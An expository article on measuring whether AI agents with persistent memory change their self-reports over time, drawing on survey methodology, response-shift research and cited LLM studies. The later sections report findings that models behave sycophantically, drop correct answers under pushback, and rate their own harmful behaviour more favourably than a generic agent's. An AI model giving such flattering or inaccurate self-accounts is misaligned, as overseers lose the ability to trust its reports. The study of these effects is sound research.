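# Testing whether an AI system with persistent memory changes what it says about itself

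## The system under test and how it produces a self-report

A self-report is an AI system's answer to a question about itself, such as what it prefers, what sort of character it has or how it is doing. Many AI assistants now keep notes, summaries or an editable description of themselves from one conversation to the next. If someone asks such a system the same question every week, its answers may change because of what it encountered between tests, its memory of earlier tests, a software update or chance. Psychologists have long had a similar problem with people who fill in the same questionnaire twice, and some of their methods can be used here, along with others that work only on software.

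In a hypothetical case, a software team runs an AI agent that fixes bugs, answers questions about the code and keeps a notes file. Every Monday a tester asks the agent many times how satisfied it is with its work, from 0 to 10, and averages the answers. The average rises from 5.0 in week 1 to 7.1 in week 10. Over the same period the notes file grows, and among reminders about build commands it now has a line recording that the team liked how the agent handled a difficult release. Before concluding that the agent has become more satisfied, one has to understand how it produces these ratings.

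### One answer, step by step

The *agent* consists of a model, a harness and a memory. The *model* is the trained network, including its weights, which are the numbers set by training. The weights stay fixed during use unless someone retrains or replaces the network. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the text the model receives, runs the model's tools, and reads and writes the memory. *Persistent memory* is stored text or other data that the harness can bring into later sessions. A *session* is one bounded conversation or task.

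*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as stateless by default, meaning that the model's cache of intermediate results lasts only for the conversation. The agent can "remember" week 1 in week 10 only because the harness puts some text in front of the model again.

So on Monday morning the harness starts by building a prompt. It takes the system instructions (standing text about what the agent is and how it should behave), adds the notes file, and puts the tester's question at the end. The model takes in all of this as one long text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and has the model compute the next set, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer y, made of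 tokens y1, y2 and so on, given a prompt p, is therefore a product:

P(y | p) = P(y1 | p) × P(y2 | p, y1) × P(y3 | p, y1, y2) × …

This has an odd consequence for self-reports. If the agent replies "7, because the release went well", the 7 came first, and the model produced the reason with the 7 already in place. Had the draw fallen on 5, the model would probably have gone on to explain a 5. (Models that write out their reasoning before they answer shift the chance into the reasoning. They don't get rid of it.)

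Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a set of tests for harmful effects of memory, write the simplest arrangement like this:

p = [M ‖ q],  y ~ f(· | p)

M is the stored memory, q is the question, and the double bar means that the harness joins the two texts into the prompt p. The second expression means that the answer y is a random draw from the probabilities that the model f assigns given that prompt. For an agent that a tester follows over months, it is worth spelling out everything that might differ between two Mondays:

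P(y | q, model, harness, memory state)

Each possible answer has a probability, given the question, the model, the harness and the *memory state*, which is the complete contents of persistent memory at one moment. Together, these probabilities make up the *answer distribution*. In week 1, the distribution might put 0.25 on the answer 4, 0.5 on 5 and 0.25 on 6, for a mean of 5.0. In week 10, it might put 0.2 on 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8, for a mean of 7.1. A single answer of 6 could come from either week. A real change requires at least a change in these probabilities, not only in the answers drawn from them.

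Each term to the right of the bar can change the distribution by itself, and the wording of the question easily does. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked Claude Opus 4, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, to choose a topic, 100 times in each of several wordings, and had a second model pick out keywords from the replies. When the prompt told the model to feel free to talk about anything, the most frequent keyword was "liminal", with 31 occurrences. When the prompt asked what the model would most like to talk about or work on, it was "consciousness", with 74. As Tagliabue and Dung point out, the two questions differ in meaning, so the result doesn't prove that the model answers arbitrarily. But a tester who tidies up the phrasing between week 1 and week 10 has still changed q.

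Replacing the model changes the function that turns the prompt into probabilities but can leave the notes unchanged. The harness determines where the memory goes in the prompt and how much of it is included. It also passes on the temperature T, a setting that raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If the reply is only a number, a temperature of 0.5 turns the week 1 probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 into roughly 0.17, 0.67 and 0.17. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the agent would answer 5 every time in week 1 and 7 every time in week 10, and the answers would not show the spread in the probabilities.

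The tester then has to extract a number from the reply. Tagliabue and Dung wrote a script for this, which recorded no score if a reply contained two different numbers. In preliminary tests, they found that most commercial models refused such questions, in the worst cases 80 to 100 per cent of the time, and they attributed this to training that discourages models from describing themselves in emotional terms. Refusals are also part of the answer distribution. An average of 7.1 covers only the replies that contained a usable number, so if the agent refused half the time in week 1 and hardly ever in week 10, the two averages describe different portions of its behaviour.

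Memory can influence answers to questions it has no bearing on. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models stored facts about a user together with a question from an unrelated part of life, and the facts inappropriately influenced the median model's answers in 53 per cent of cases. They had searched for combinations likely to cause this, so the figure does not show how often it happens in ordinary use. The result does show that a note can affect an answer about job satisfaction without mentioning the subject.

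### Where the memory sits

The simplest kind of persistent memory is a file that the harness loads every time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way. It starts each session with an empty context, then loads instruction files that people write and the start of MEMORY.md, an index of notes that the agent writes for itself. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. In the example, the line about the release could be on disk in week 10 and still have no effect on the answer, because it is line 210 and so past the limit.

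OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own machines, loads a set of files at the start of a session. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, it cuts off each file at 20,000 characters and the set at 60,000 by default. Its instructions restrict the long-term memory file to private sessions with the main user, so when someone asks about satisfaction in a group chat, the agent answers from a different prompt than it would in a private session.

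Other memory enters only when it seems relevant. Claude Code keeps detailed notes in separate topic files, which the agent opens when it needs them. The Claude app can search old conversations, and the search shows up as a visible step in the chat, as described in Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. ChatGPT draws on past chats when they are likely to improve a response, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. With memory of this sort, the same question in the same memory state can lead to different prompts, since the agent may open a file on one attempt and leave it closed on the next. The formula then needs a sum over the possible prompts:

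P(y | q, model, harness, memory state) = Σp P(p | q, model, harness, memory state) × P(y | p)

Suppose the agent opens its file of team feedback in half of its attempts, and its answers average 8.0 when it does and 6.2 when it doesn't. The overall average is 7.1, which isn't the average for either prompt. Testers can see this only if they log the prompts along with the answers.

Running summaries are a third arrangement. ChatGPT's current memory continually updates a broad summary of relevant context, while an older version, still available to some users, keeps a list of separate items. The Claude app, by contrast, used to rewrite a summary of past chats every 24 hours, and still does for some business customers, but now saves individual topics during the conversation. OpenClaw has a background process called dreaming that distils the agent's daily notes into its long-term file, so the agent's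 memory can change overnight without anyone talking to it. A copy of the notes made on Friday may therefore not match what the agent had in memory on Monday.

Most of this memory is about the user. Claude Code, for instance, sorts its notes into the user's role and preferences, feedback on the agent's work, ongoing projects, and pointers to outside information. Feedback is the most likely of these to be relevant to a question about satisfaction, though only indirectly.

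OpenClaw also has a file about the agent itself, a self-description that the harness loads every session. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the starting text for this file, opens by telling the agent that it is "becoming someone". It includes instructions to have opinions and preferences, and ends with "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." If the agent in the example worked from such a file, it could write in week 4 that it enjoys its job, and that sentence would be in the model's context when it was asked the question in week 10. Because the agent has a standing instruction to have preferences and revise its account of itself, some of the change from 5.0 to 7.1 might also come from following that instruction. The self-description can also be moved to another harness. Nous Research supplies a script that copies an OpenClaw agent's SOUL.md into its own agent, Hermes,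 and converts the other memory files to Hermes's format, which preserves much of the memory.

Finally, an agent can store experience in its weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey and proposal, uses the term "adaptive parametric memory" for weights or small add-on modules that keep learning after deployment. Such memory works without any text in the prompt, but it is much harder to inspect or delete item by item because one experience may be spread over many parameters. In the formula, the experience has moved from the memory state into the model. This is so far mostly a research topic, and the memory features described above all store information outside the model. OpenAI says it may use personal chats to improve its models if the user allows it, but that is training for a general product, not one agent's private memory.

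### Why anyone asks more than once

One reason to test a model's self-reports is concern for the welfare of AI systems. Nobody knows whether current models have any welfare, but some developers and philosophers think the possibility is serious enough to investigate, and asking the model is an obvious place to start. Anthropic included a welfare assessment in the 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models, the report it published alongside them. Tagliabue and Dung report that Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a way to end abusive conversations, and described this as part of its welfare research. A developer that plans to act on a model's self-reports needs to know whether the model would give the same ones a week later.

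People also want to know whether a model has a stable character to report on. Tagliabue and Dung's second experiment, in a version they updated in May 2026, tests this. They adapted a 42-item questionnaire on psychological wellbeing, written for humans, for four models. Each model completed it once at temperature 0 and 20 times at 0.7, first in a plain version and then with various distractions, such as instructions to add a flower emoji after every word or to dislike cats. This produced 504 runs and 21,168 answers. The distractions generally shifted the scores, although some patterns persisted. Every item went to the model in a separate call with no memory of the others, so the results are evidence about the model but not about the effect of ten weeks of notes.

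Testing for changes in self-reports is also useful to the user of an agent with a file like SOUL.md. The template includes an instruction to tell the user if the agent changes the file, and giving the agent a questionnaire regularly gives the user a second way to notice changes.

### What a tester can do with an agent and not with a person

A psychologist who asks someone about job satisfaction gets one answer per visit. Asking again five minutes later mostly measures whether the person remembers the first answer, and the psychologist can't go back and ask the person as they were ten weeks ago.

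When an agent's memory consists of files, a tester can save and copy it. OpenClaw recommends keeping the agent's workspace under git, a version-control program that stores a snapshot of the files at each commit, and explains how to copy the workspace to another machine. The tester can thus start a copy of the agent (a fork) from the week 1 notes, ask it the question, and delete it. Repeating this a hundred times from the same notes gives a hundred independent draws from one distribution.

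Uddin and colleagues recorded the full memory state before and after every session of their simulated users. Over a simulated quarter, the average user had 1,991 sessions and about 1,171 changes to memory, 37 per cent of which revised or deleted existing content. A busy agent's memory in week 10 may well lack things it held in week 1, which is a good reason to save every state and not only the latest.

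A tester has less control over a commercial assistant. ChatGPT's temporary chats offer the most control, because the user can let them draw on existing memories without adding new ones. A tester can therefore repeat questions without changing the memory. But OpenAI warns that the memory summary shown to users may leave out things ChatGPT can use, so a tester cannot rely on it to copy the whole memory state. In the Claude app, a full memory reset is permanent.

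Even OpenClaw's git snapshot doesn't capture the whole agent. The transcripts of past sessions and the state of the memory index are in a database outside the workspace, so a tester who restores only the notes may get different search results from those the agent got at the time. The snapshot also doesn't include the model. If the agent calls a model on a company's servers, a tester in week 10 can restore the notes from week 1 exactly and still be using a newer model with them.

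## What counts as a real change in a self-report

When the bug-fixing agent's average satisfaction rating rises from 5.0 to 7.1, people who call the change real may mean that it isn't a sampling fluke, that the agent's work caused it rather than the weekly test, or that the agent is now more satisfied. These claims need different evidence, and the earlier ones can be true when the later ones are false. So it helps to ask separately whether the answer distribution changed, what caused the change, and what the change shows about the agent.

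### A change in the distribution

Suppose the tester uses exactly the same question in both weeks, and write P1(y) and P10(y) for the probability of answer y in week 1 and week 10. The self-report has changed if these probabilities differ for at least one answer. The averages alone can hide this. In week 1 the agent answered 4, 5 or 6, with 5 the most common. If in week 10 it answered 3 half the time and 7 the other half, the average would still be 5.0, although the agent would never answer 5 any more. One way to measure the whole difference is the total variation distance:

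D = ½ × Σy |P10(y) − P1(y)|

D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. In the running example it is 0.8, because 6 is the only answer that occurs in both weeks and the smaller of its two probabilities is 0.2. Refusals can go into the sum as one more possible answer.

This definition doesn't depend on what the agent is like inside or on what causes a change. If a tester raised the sampling temperature in week 10, the resulting change in the distribution would count as real, even though it would reveal little about the agent.

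### What would have happened without the test

Survey researchers who interview the same people repeatedly (a panel) worry that the interviews themselves affect the answers. *Panel Conditioning*, a chapter on the problem, describes it as a difference between the answers that experienced respondents give and the answers they would have given if they were taking part for the first time. The same comparison works for an agent. The *attributable change* is the part of the change that would have occurred without the testing. If m stands for the average answer, then

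m10(tested) − m1 = [m10(untested) − m1] + [m10(tested) − m10(untested)]

The first bracket is the attributable change and the second is the effect of the testing. Suppose the tester copies the agent before the first Monday and gives the copy the same work for ten weeks, but doesn't ask it the questions until week 10. If the copy then averages 6.3, the attributable change is 1.3 points and the effect of the testing is 0.8. Researchers can run this untested version of an agent, but they can't observe an untested version of the same person, so in human studies they have to compare different people. Copies can diverge by chance, so the tested and untested averages in week 10 should each come from several copies.

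The 1.3 points may not all come from the agent's experience. If the developer updated the model in week 6, the update affected both tested and untested copies, and its effect is included in the 1.3 points.

An obvious objection to subtracting the effect of the tests is that they are as much a part of the agent's history as anything else it did. If ten weeks of questions have left it with notes about its own satisfaction, and those notes now affect its answers, then they are part of what the agent has become. The figure of 6.3 describes a different agent that was never tested.

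The objection is right that the effects of testing are real. If the tests continue, 7.1 is a better forecast for next Monday than 6.3. But the tester wanted to know how ten weeks of software work changed the answers, and 0.8 points of the rise came from the weekly questionnaire, so the tester subtracts them to isolate the effect of the work. Another team that gave the same agent the same work without the questionnaire shouldn't expect to see those 0.8 points.

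*Panel Conditioning*, a 2012 conference paper by Yan and Eckman with the same title as the chapter, distinguishes two effects of asking. An interview can change a person's actual situation or opinions, or it can change only how the person reports them. Researchers usually can't tell which has happened, but Yan and Eckman could, because they had government payment records to compare with German households' answers about whether they received unemployment benefit. Among 1,547 households drawn from benefit recipients and interviewed four times, the share reporting the benefit fell by 17.8 percentage points between the first and last interviews. According to the records, the share actually receiving it fell by 20.6 points.

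The gap arose because people's answers became more accurate over time. They under-reported the benefit by 5.4 points in the first interview but by only 2.5 in the fourth. This made the estimate of change worse, because a constant error would have cancelled out in the subtraction. An agent whose answers become franker between week 1 and week 10 would cause the same problem.

Yan and Eckman also found that the odds of a household having left the benefit rose by 28 per cent with each additional interview, and took this as some evidence that the interviews prompted people to change their situation. The evidence is weak, because each additional interview also meant another year had passed, and people leave benefits over time anyway. Repeated surveys also don't always cause errors of this sort. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* reports little evidence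 of them in the Center's large American panel. Testers therefore can't assume that the effect will be the same size in one setting as in another.

### When the scale changes, or the question does

Even if the tester has established that the distribution changed and that the tests didn't cause it, the rise of 1.3 points could mean several things. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give the example of a person with chronic back pain who rates it 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. The person then has an attack of renal colic, which is extremely painful, and afterwards rates the back pain 3. The back hurts as much as before, but the person now imagines a worse pain as a 10.

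Psychologists call this *response shift*. Howard and colleagues coined the term in 1979, after people who had gone through a programme to make them less dogmatic rated themselves as more dogmatic than before. In interviews, the same people described the programme as beneficial, and Howard and colleagues suspected that their standards for dogmatism had changed. Three years earlier, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager had sorted changes in ratings into three types. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) defines them clearly. In *alpha change*, the thing people rate has changed, but their scale and their understanding of the concept have not. In *beta change*, people use the scale differently, so they might give the same behaviour a 2 on one occasion and a 3 on the next. In *gamma change*, their understanding of the concept itself has changed.

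All three are easiest to see in an agent when the tester asks about behavior that is also logged. Suppose the tester asks how often the agent checks with the team before changing code, on a scale from 0 (never) to 10 (always), and the average answer rises from 5 to 7.

- The log might show that the agent checked before half its changes in week 1 and before 70 per cent in week 10, because the team had asked it to check more. This is alpha change.
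- If the log shows 50 per cent in both weeks, the notes may now describe another agent on the project that hardly ever checks, and the answer of 7 reflects the comparison. This is beta change.
- The log might again show 50 per cent in both weeks, but the notes have begun to count reading a design document as checking with the team. The agent is answering a different question, so this is gamma change.

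These would look the same without the log, and no log records satisfaction. After reading a note about a disastrous release, an agent could rate an ordinary Monday a 7 by comparison. A note that defines a good week as one in which every test passes could turn a question about satisfaction into a question about tests. Response-shift researchers also consider changes in what matters most to the respondent. For instance, someone left with lasting disabilities after a car crash may come to give good relationships more weight than physical ability when judging their quality of life. Similarly, an agent's notes could lead it to give the team's feedback more weight in its answer than the kind of work it gets.

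Vanier and colleagues put all of this into one definition. Response shift occurs when the change in the score isn't fully explained by change in the thing the questionnaire is supposed to measure. In symbols, there is response shift if

ψ1(observed change | target change) ≠ ψ2(observed change | target change, other variables)

where ψ1 and ψ2 are the distributions of the observed change given what stands after the bar. If the log tells the tester how far the checking rate moved, then nothing else should improve the prediction of how far the rating moved. If it helps to know that the notes mention a careless colleague, the rating has picked up something besides the checking rate. On its own, this condition catches too much. A practice effect, meaning a change that comes from having done the test before, can break it too, and so can a change in the order of the questions. Vanier and colleagues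 list these as rival explanations that researchers have to rule out, since response shift also requires a change in meaning. For an agent, a line in the notes such as "I answered 7 last week" could make another 7 more likely without altering what 7 means.

Bedeian and colleagues suggested a way to detect a changed scale. For each item on a questionnaire, people rate both how things are now and how they would like them to be. The ideal ratings serve as a fixed point, and the researcher fits a line through each person's ideal ratings from the two occasions:

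ideal at time 2 = a + b × ideal at time 1

If a is 0 and b is 1, the person is using the scale as before. If b is 1 and a is not 0, the whole scale has moved up or down, and if b is not 1, it has stretched or shrunk. The researcher then uses the same equation to convert the old ratings of how things are to the new scale. For example, if the agent's ideal ratings are one point higher on every item in week 10, its actual rating of 5.0 from week 1 becomes 6.0 on the new scale, and the difference shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.1. If the two sets of ideal ratings hardly correlate, the items may have changed meaning, and no adjustment will make the old and new ratings comparable.

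The method depends on the ideals being a stable reference point, and Bedeian and colleagues secure this largely by definition, because they count any true change in an ideal as gamma change. That is harder to accept for an agent with an editable self-description, where the agent or someone else may have written in a new ideal last week. The tester could instead have the agent rate the same written account of another agent's week on both occasions. A different rating would suggest that the agent is using the scale differently. The review *Critical examination of current response shift methods* notes that this kind of test requires people to rate the described cases in the way they rate their own.

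Howard and colleagues proposed asking people after the programme to rate how they had been before it. This method suits an agent badly because in week 10 its only information about week 1 comes from its notes, which may include the old rating. The tester can do better by using the saved memory from week 1.

### Notes, edits and copies

Suppose the agent writes "I enjoy release work" in its notes in week 4, and in week 10 it gives this as the reason for a high rating. The answer distribution has changed, even if the agent merely read the sentence out. An agent of this kind can carry something from week 4 to week 10 only by reading its notes, so excluding such answers would exclude every change due to memory. Whether the change is attributable to the testing depends on how the sentence got into the notes. The testing caused the change if the agent wrote the sentence in reply to the tester's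 question, but if the agent wrote it after a release, an untested copy might well have written something similar.

It is harder to tell what the change shows about the agent, and the answer depends on what else the note affects. If the agent also picks release tasks more often when the team offers it a choice, the note has influenced more than the questionnaire. If the note affects only the answer to this one question, the tester has learned only that the sentence is in the file, which reading the file would also have shown.

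Now suppose a member of the team wrote the sentence. The model gets the same text either way, so its answers change in the same way. The change would also have occurred without the test, so it is attributable as defined above. "Attributable" rules out only the testing as a cause, and doesn't mean that the agent learned anything from its work. To find out who wrote the sentence, the tester needs a record of changes to the memory, such as a git history.

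An unrelated edit can affect a model's answer to a question. In an experiment with a wellbeing questionnaire, Tagliabue and Dung added an instruction to dislike cats. Claude Sonnet 4's total, on a scale from 42 to 294, rose from 170.3 to 198.0, and Claude Opus 4's rose from 177.7 to 195.5. The total of a third model, Hermes 3.1, fell from 160.7 to 154.7. The increases are unlikely to mean that disliking cats improved Claude's wellbeing. Opus 4 also scored higher with every other distraction, including an instruction to put its reply in a code block, so its increase may have had nothing to do with cats.

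When an agent has been copied, any claim about change has to refer to one *trajectory*, meaning the whole history of one copy from the common starting state. For example, two copies of the agent might start from the same week 1 state, both averaging 5.0. One spends ten weeks on releases and the other on old bugs, and in week 10 they average 7.1 and 5.2. We can say how much each copy changed, but no single figure describes how much "the agent" changed.

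If both copies had received identical tasks and still ended up with different self-reports, the difference would be due to chance. One token sampled differently in week 2 can lead to a different note, which the harness then loads into every later session. Each copy's change would still be real, but neither would show how ten weeks of such work usually changes a self-report. To measure the usual effect, the tester has to average over many copies.

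Tagliabue and Dung mention the view that every conversation with a language model produces a distinct individual, so if models are persons at all, each new conversation creates a new person. On this view, different individuals answered in week 1 and week 10, even though nobody copied the system. The measured difference between the two answer distributions would be the same, but the tester could not claim that anyone had changed their mind.

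### Whether self-reports match behaviour

If a rating rises, researchers can check whether anything else about the agent has also changed. They can compare ratings with measurements from inside the network, discussed in the section on practice effects, and with the model's behavior.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models four tasks, each preceded by a questionnaire about the specific behaviour it measured. One task was a card game in which the models chose how many cards to turn over, with more cards meaning more risk. Its questionnaire asked, for example, whether they intended to turn over cards carefully. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had the models answer a moral dilemma, showed them someone else's conflicting opinion, and counted how often they switched. For honesty, the models rated their confidence in factual answers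 and then rated it again on review. A word-association test measured implicit bias.

Each model went through 54 combinations of settings and questionnaire versions. Kocielnik and colleagues then calculated how closely answers and behaviour went together across these combinations, as a correlation between −1 and 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. They did this once with the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation, and once in separate conversations. They also checked how well the answers, and the behaviour, matched from one setup to the other. Kocielnik and colleagues obtained these averages:

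| Task | Answers with behaviour, same conversation | Answers with behaviour, separate conversations | Answers across the two setups | Behaviour across the two setups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The sycophancy row matters most for anyone who tests an agent repeatedly. The models described themselves fairly consistently (0.59), but their behaviour showed no consistency (−0.02). A tester could therefore get steady answers for ten weeks from an agent whose sycophancy varied with whatever else was in its context. On implicit bias, the more firmly the models said they intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped their associations were. An agent's answers about bias could therefore improve while its behaviour got worse.

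The good match on sycophancy within one conversation seems to have come from the questionnaire. Its two versions described opposite policies, judging independently or deferring when unsure, and the models tended to adopt whichever one they had just considered. The match disappeared when the models could no longer see the questionnaire. Across all four tasks combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations.

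Persistent memory may make this distinction harder to draw. If the agent's answers from Monday are saved in its notes, they will be in the prompt on Tuesday, and the two sessions start to resemble a single conversation. The agent might then act in line with its answers because it had given them, and the tester might mistake this effect of the questionnaire for proof that the answers were already accurate before the test. This is an extrapolation, since Kocielnik and colleagues used short exchanges without memory, and all 11 models date from 2025 or earlier.

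Scores on a standard personality questionnaire, which asks about broad traits such as agreeableness, correlated only weakly with honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking. Even within one conversation, the best correlations were only 0.06 to 0.07. A change in an agent's agreeableness score is therefore poor evidence that the agent will behave differently in any particular situation.

In another part of the study, the researchers gave the models 30 different character descriptions. This generally made the models' answers about themselves more consistent between conversations, but models whose answers had not matched their behaviour before still showed no match. For honesty, the correlation between answers and behaviour in separate conversations fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Someone who rewrote an agent's SOUL.md might therefore see a clear and steady change in its self-reports but little corresponding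 change in its behaviour.

Even a self-report that matches behaviour may contain little information about the particular model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine evaluations, on topics such as sycophancy, misuse and lying under pressure, to measure how often models behaved in certain ways in different situations. In one, they counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pushback in each academic subject. They then asked the models to predict their own rates. They tested 12 configurations from six companies and labs: six small or mid-sized models, and three leading models, each run with and without a reasoning step.

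Models' predictions of their own behaviour correlated with what they did at 0.04 when they had only a description of the situation, and at 0.24 when they could see the exact test questions. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked a model about "capable AI agents in general", its answers correlated with its own behaviour at 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated with it at 0.35. The leading models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than the small models', although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest improvement.

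Asking a model about itself did make one consistent difference. Where a high rate was harmful, the models put their own rate 0.15 lower on average than a generic agent's. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the rest. A constant bias toward flattering self-reports would cancel out when a tester subtracts the week 1 answer from the week 10 answer. If the notes made the bias stronger or weaker, the difference would show up as a change in the self-report.

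A tester can use the generic question as a control. Every Monday, after the usual question, the agent also rates how satisfied a typical coding agent would be in this job. If that rating goes from 5.2 to 7.0 while the agent's own goes from 5.0 to 7.1, only 0.3 points of the agent's 2.1-point rise are specific to it. The rest may mean that the notes now make the job sound pleasant. The low correlations that Blandfort and Pawar found are a good reason to run this check, but they don't prove that a rise in satisfaction is generic, because the study tested whether models know which situations bring out a behaviour, not whether their ratings follow changes over time.

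In Blandfort and Pawar's results, a model's predictions reached 0.19 when it could read its own measured record. Claude Sonnet 4, predicting the same model from the same record, reached 0.28. An agent with a good log in its memory might thus describe itself quite accurately by week 10, but so might any other capable reader of the log. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on their own records. The training improved some narrow predictions but also changed the models' behaviour, so their self-descriptions were partly out of date. An agent that relies on old notes could have the same problem.

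Tagliabue and Dung got a more favourable result in an experiment on preferences. They first asked three Claude models, in separate calls, what they would like to talk about. Each model then spent 30 sessions exploring a virtual building with four rooms, which contained coding problems, repetitive tasks, criticism of the model, and letters on its favourite topics. When the models could move freely, those letters made up 55 per cent of what Claude Sonnet 4 read and 42 per cent for Claude Opus 4, compared with 25 per cent for an even spread. The figure for Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 26 per cent, so its stated interests hardly predicted its choices. Each model got letters only on its own topics, so the design can't fully separate an interest in those topics from a general preference for philosophical letters over tasks and criticism.

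In some sessions, Tagliabue and Dung attached coins to the rooms. When the room with criticism paid 20 coins per visit and the favourite room only 2, Opus 4 still read more of its favourite letters than of any other kind, though their share fell to 33 per cent. Sonnet 4's share fell to 25 per cent, and it now read more criticism than anything else. Nobody had told the models what the coins were for. In the weekly test, it would be useful to add a choice between real tasks to the satisfaction question, provided the tester keeps the stakes the same every time, because Sonnet 4's choices changed a great deal between conditions without any change to the model.

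## How much answers vary when nothing has changed

Suppose the tester restores the agent's week 1 notes on two Mondays in a row, keeps the model and harness the same, and asks about satisfaction 30 times each Monday in several wordings. The average is 5.0 on the first Monday and 5.7 on the second. The agent hasn't changed, so the 0.7-point difference must come from the random draws, the servers, the wording and order of the questions, or something else in the prompt that day. The tester needs to know how large such differences usually are before drawing conclusions from the rise to 7.1.

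### The draw, and what remains at temperature zero

The random draws are the easiest source to deal with. The usual measure of spread is the *variance* (the average squared distance from the mean) or its square root, the *standard deviation*. The agent's week 1 answers, a mix of 4s, 5s and 6s, have a variance of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. The average of n independent answers has a variance of 0.5/n, so with 30 answers its standard deviation is only 0.13.

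Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that runs with the same seed, model, prompt and numerical environment come out the same every time. The seed is the number that starts the software's random-number generator. A tester who fixes it to remove random variation, and keeps everything else the same, is repeating a single draw. If that draw is a 4, thirty runs will produce thirty 4s, and the average of 4.0 will look very precise.

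Questions about the model itself may produce more spread than other questions. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, put twelve questions to Google's Gemini, 30 times each, in separate conversations at temperature 0.7. Four concerned the model's own subjective experience, four were open philosophical questions such as whether the universe has a purpose, and four had checkable answers. A language model condensed every reply to a short claim, and software turned each claim into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Balani and Panda then compared all 435 pairs of claims for each question:

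instability = 1 − average similarity of the pairs

Average instability was 0.343 for the questions about experience, 0.192 for the philosophical ones and 0.105 for the checkable ones. Only the questions about experience followed a prompt that told the model to keep its attention on its own processing, so either the prompt or the subject could have caused the extra spread. The measure also picks up differences between responses that give the same answer. Gemini got all four checkable questions right every time, yet one of them, a check of some code, scored 0.187, slightly more than the question about free will. An instability of 0.343 therefore doesn't mean that the model contradicted itself a third of the time. The result is still a good reason to measure the spread on the self-report question itself rather than use a figure from a factual test.

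Even at temperature 0, answers can differ because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to how servers batch requests. A server processes many users' prompts together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is.

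These tiny differences can change the output when the two top tokens are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, and a long reply has many places where that can happen. *The Unseen Variable*, an online summary of the Thinking Machines work, reports that a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. With software that kept the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 were identical. Fixing the seed does not reliably prevent this variation, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

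For a one-number rating, temperature 0 can make the problem worse. Suppose the model gives 5 and 6 almost the same probability. At temperature 0, a rounding error caused by a change in server load could turn every 5 into a 6, raising the average by a full point. At temperature 1, the same error would change the two probabilities very slightly, so the average of many draws would barely change.

### Wording and order

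The largest test of wording and order is PERSIST, which Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) describe in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They collected more than two million responses from 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. The models rated 71 statements from two personality questionnaires on a scale from 1 to 5. In one set of tests, they shuffled the statements into 250 random orders, and in another they used 100 paraphrases of each statement. They ran nearly everything at temperature 0, so apart from any rounding effects, the spread in those answers comes from order and wording.

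Shuffling alone changed the scores considerably. Larger models varied less than small ones, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points, equivalent to about 0.75 points on a 0 to 10 scale. The large models may have varied less partly because their average scores were closer to the ends of the scale, where answers have less room to vary. Rewriting the statements for AI systems, so that "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects", did not clearly change how much the scores varied.

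Order mattered because the models answered all the statements in a single conversation, where they could see their earlier answers. A tester can remove this effect by asking each question in a fresh fork, but that might not make the answers steadier. When Tosato and colleagues compared paraphrased questions with and without the conversation history, the 19 models under 50 billion parameters were much steadier without it, but the four larger ones were steadier with it. For those four, paraphrasing also caused more spread than shuffling did. An agent built on a large model may therefore be more sensitive to how a question is phrased than to what came before it, although four models are weak evidence for this.

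PERSIST didn't vary the order of the answer options. Tosato and colleagues cite Sclar and colleagues, who found that accuracy could differ by up to 76 percentage points between prompts with the same meaning, and that even an extra space or a new order of options had large effects. The 76-point figure is extreme and comes from tasks with right answers. For self-reports, a tester can easily check for this kind of effect by reversing the scale in half the runs, so that 10 means "not at all satisfied". Labels can matter too. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites an example from other researchers in which models' moral judgements shifted when "Case 1" became "(A)".

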